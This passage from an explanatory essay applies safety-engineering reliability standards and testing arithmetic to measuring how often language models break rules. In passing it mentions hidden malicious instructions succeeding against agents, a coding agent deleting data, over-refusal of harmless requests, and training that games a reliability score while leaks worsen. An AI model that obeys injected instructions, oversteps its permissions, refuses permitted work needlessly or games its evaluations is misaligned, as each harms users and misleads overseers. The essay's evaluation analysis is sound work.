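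The standard has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The figures below come from its counterpart for the process industry, IEC 61511-1, published by the IEC (2003):

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
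| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column covers systems that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown. The HSE sets the limit at one demand a year. The right-hand column covers systems that act more often than that or continuously, so it would include a chatbot that receives harmful requests every day.

Confusing the columns leads to large errors. Suppose an agent handles 100 tasks an hour. At the lenient end of SIL 4, the right-hand column allows one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or one in 10 billion tasks. Reading the middle column instead would allow one in 10,000 tasks, a million times as many failures. Summaries of the standard also differ from this table. Rabanser and colleagues describe SIL 4 as a failure probability below one in 100,000, which is the strict end of the per-demand band rather than its upper limit.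 The HSE gives one in a million as the lowest figure anyone can claim for a rarely used system, ten times lower than the lowest figure in the table.

Under IEC 61511-1, plant designers should avoid relying on a single SIL 4 function where they reasonably can, because such performance is so hard to achieve and maintain. They should consider making the process inherently safer or adding layers of protection. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be to keep backups that it can't reach, or to take away its permission to delete. Designers who use an ordinary control system as a protective layer must also assume that it reduces risk by less than a factor of ten if it wasn't built to the standard. A cautious operator could likewise assume that an unproven monitoring model catches less than 90% of violations.

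Aviation's best-known target, which Rabanser and colleagues cite from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this figure comes from a target of fewer than one accident per ten million hours from all of an aircraft's systems. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill people, each gets a hundredth of that total. A developer whose model has many prohibitions would likewise have to divide the tolerable harm among them.

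A target of one failure in a billion is less extreme than it sounds when applied to a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini note that 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also point out that the target excluded software faults.

In addition to using probabilities, the FAA's guidance on system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, requires designers to assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to ensure that its failure would not be catastrophic. Multiple failures count as one unless the designers can show that they are independent. By this principle, three copies of one model that check each other's work would count as a single component, and no measured violation probability, however low, would justify making them the only barrier to a catastrophe.

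Neither approach was designed to handle attackers. The IEC guide leaves out precautions against unauthorised people interfering with a system, and the FAA's definition of an external event excludes sabotage.

### Why testing cannot demonstrate extreme reliability

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, calculates how long testers would have to run a system to check a target like aviation's. A failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate.

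Littlewood and Strigini then considered two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Common bugs show up early, and the remaining ones are increasingly rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

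The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. With one input per second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If the failures aren't independent, the chance of system failure could be as high as 1% per hour. Testing for independence means looking for inputs on which two versions fail at once. In a good enough system, these are as rare as the system failures that the testers already couldn't measure. When other researchers compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

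Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after a period without failures. In terms of answers, after n clean ones, the chance that the next m will also be clean is

n / (n + m)

There is therefore only an even chance of going as long again without a failure. For a chatbot that gives ten million relevant answers a day, the formula gives:

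| Clean test answers | Chance of no violation on the first day |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 9% |
| 10 million | 50% |
| 100 million | 91% |
| 1 billion | 99% |

An observer who starts with a favourable opinion can be more confident than this, but needs grounds for that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants to claim a typical failure-free time of a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing would essentially have to believe the claim before testing. A good record with earlier products adds little. If a method has produced five successful systems out of five, their formula gives a 6/7 chance, or 86%, that the sixth will succeed.

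Measuring software reliability can still be useful despite the findings of the 1993 papers. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that it matters for showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them. How much a tester can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

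They also object to using their argument as an excuse. In their view, regulators had demanded extremely low failure rates and, because nobody could demonstrate them, certified software based on how its makers had developed it. They would prefer an openly weaker requirement, at least early in a system's life, and a public decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### What carries over to language models

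The arithmetic applies to any system that testers judge by sampling. Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of identical copies at once and needn't wait for real traffic. Butler and Finelli considered a similar case, in which a system receives one input a day but each test takes only a tenth of a second. That system would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet their target. If each test of the coding agent cost 10 cents, the 110 million clean tests would cost $11 million, which a large developer could afford.

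Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, but that confidence then depended more on whatever decides whether an output is correct, which for a language model is the judge. If the judge misses half of all violations, the operator needs 220 million tests with no detected violations to support the same claim.

Open-ended inputs are a bigger problem. Flight-control software receives readings from a known set of sensors, while a chatbot may receive any text at all. Even for ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that testers had no way to predict it in one environment from tests in another. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a useful claim must be explicit, because no system is dependable under all conditions. A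 tester can check the claim "fewer than one violation per million requests in this product, with this system prompt and these tools", but not "the model is 99.9999% safe", because the second claim doesn't specify the conditions or what counts as safe.

Engineers in other fields can sometimes make up for a short test by making it harsher than real use. They can overload a beam, for example, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. Software rarely has a comparable scale of stress, and neither do most rules for language models. A model that follows a rule under an elaborate attack may still break it when a request is simply reworded. The forecasts of rare violations described earlier are meant to supply such a scale, but they fail when deployment includes a kind of request that the test left out.

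Updates also weaken old evidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, so confidence in the repaired program has to come from running it for a long time without failure. Similarly, retraining a model can change its behaviour in contexts unrelated to the problem the developer meant to fix, so even a billion answers that followed the rule before an update are only indirect evidence about the updated model.

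Conventional software can be entirely correct, in which case it never fails, and Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating good development practice as evidence for that possibility. A language model that samples from nearly every possible token can't be perfect in this sense, but the software around it can come closer. For example, if the access controls work, an agent without credentials for the production database can't delete it, whatever text the model produces.

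### Stricter limits for more autonomous systems

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes. If safety were one of four equally weighted parts, an agent that caused a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks and behaved perfectly in the rest would score 0.99 for safety, and its overall score would be only 0.0025 lower than that of an agent with no violations. The team therefore treats any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

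Their separate safety score has a similar weakness. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, counting a low-severity violation as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks both get 0.99, so an operator also needs the count at each level of severity.

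Rabanser and colleagues also argue that requirements should become stricter as agents become more autonomous. A coding assistant that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful if a programmer reviews its work, but the same success rate may be unacceptable in an agent whose output takes effect immediately. Under the formula, if a reviewer catches 90% of violations, removing the reviewer means that the violation probability has to fall tenfold, and further if the agent then handles more tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to full use, but warn that a good score is necessary, not sufficient, for deployment.

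### Published rates and required rates

A developer can publish a violation rate without saying what rate it requires. GPT-6 Astra, for example, resisted 99.79% of hidden malicious instructions in OpenAI's test, so an operator whose agents meet 1,000 similar attacks a year should expect about two to succeed. That may be tolerable for an agent that summarises web pages, but not for one that can transfer money. The published rate is useful because each operator can put it into the formula, but a standard also requires someone to state the violation rate at which they would delay or withdraw a model.

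Ratings in words, such as Anthropic's "low" for catastrophic alignment risk, are harder to use. Aviation had a similar difficulty with terms such as "extremely improbable", and in 1982 the FAA began attaching numbers to them to supplement engineering judgment. Developers could also attach numbers to their ratings, so that outsiders could roughly check whether the test evidence is strong enough to support them.

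### Absolute prohibitions and rules that need judgement

Users and operators can't lift hard rules like OpenAI's, but the model can still break them. A numerical target for consistency makes the most sense for these rules, because people can usually agree on what counts as a violation and the correct verdict doesn't change with the user's preferences.

Many other rules require judgement, such as "minimize harm" or "don't give regulated advice". A limit of one violation in 1,000 would be meaningless for these rules, because judges disagree so often that switching judges would change the measured rate by far more than that. A tester could instead set a strict limit for cases on which well-informed people agree. For disputed cases, it would be more useful to check whether the model considered the relevant facts and gave a defensible reason.

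Making a model's verdicts on a vague rule more consistent can do harm. Suppose a rule has two reasonable readings and its author intended the second. If the model switches between them, it is wrong some of the time, but the author may notice the variation and realize that the wording is unclear. If the model is trained to give the same verdict every time, it may settle on the first reading and be wrong for every user while scoring perfectly on consistency. The author should clarify the rule before the model is trained to apply it consistently.

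### What strictness costs

A developer can usually reduce violations by making a model refuse more readily, but the model will then refuse more harmless requests too. Suppose a chatbot receives ten million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A stricter version cuts the violation rate on harmful requests from 1% to 0.1%, but raises the refusal rate on harmless requests from 0.5% to 1%. It prevents nine violations a day and refuses about 50,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 5,600 for each violation prevented.

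A stricter version of a rule is better only if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm its extra refusals cause. Extra refusals are justified when a violation could help someone poison a city's water supply, but not when the violation is a tasteless joke. Some refusals are serious in themselves, for example when a nurse asks about a dangerous dose. Safety systems in process plants can also shut down a plant for no reason, and the IEC standard requires engineers to specify a maximum rate for these false shutdowns. A target for violations should likewise come with a limit on wrongful refusals.

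A numerical target also gives developers a reason to train models specifically to meet it. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising a reliability score without fixing the underlying failures would create a false sense of security. Schwarzer and Niekum's password experiment showed how this can happen. Training made a forecast more accurate, while the worst leak became several times more likely.

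Repeated testing can make a target ineffective even if the developer never trains on the test prompts. Under the rule of three, a model whose violation rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing with no violations. A developer who tests 20 such versions has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes and can be released. To reduce that chance to 5%, each version would need about twice as many samples without a violation. The testers would also have to keep their prompts private and draw new ones for each version, because a developer who has seen the prompts can fix those particular failures and leave the others.
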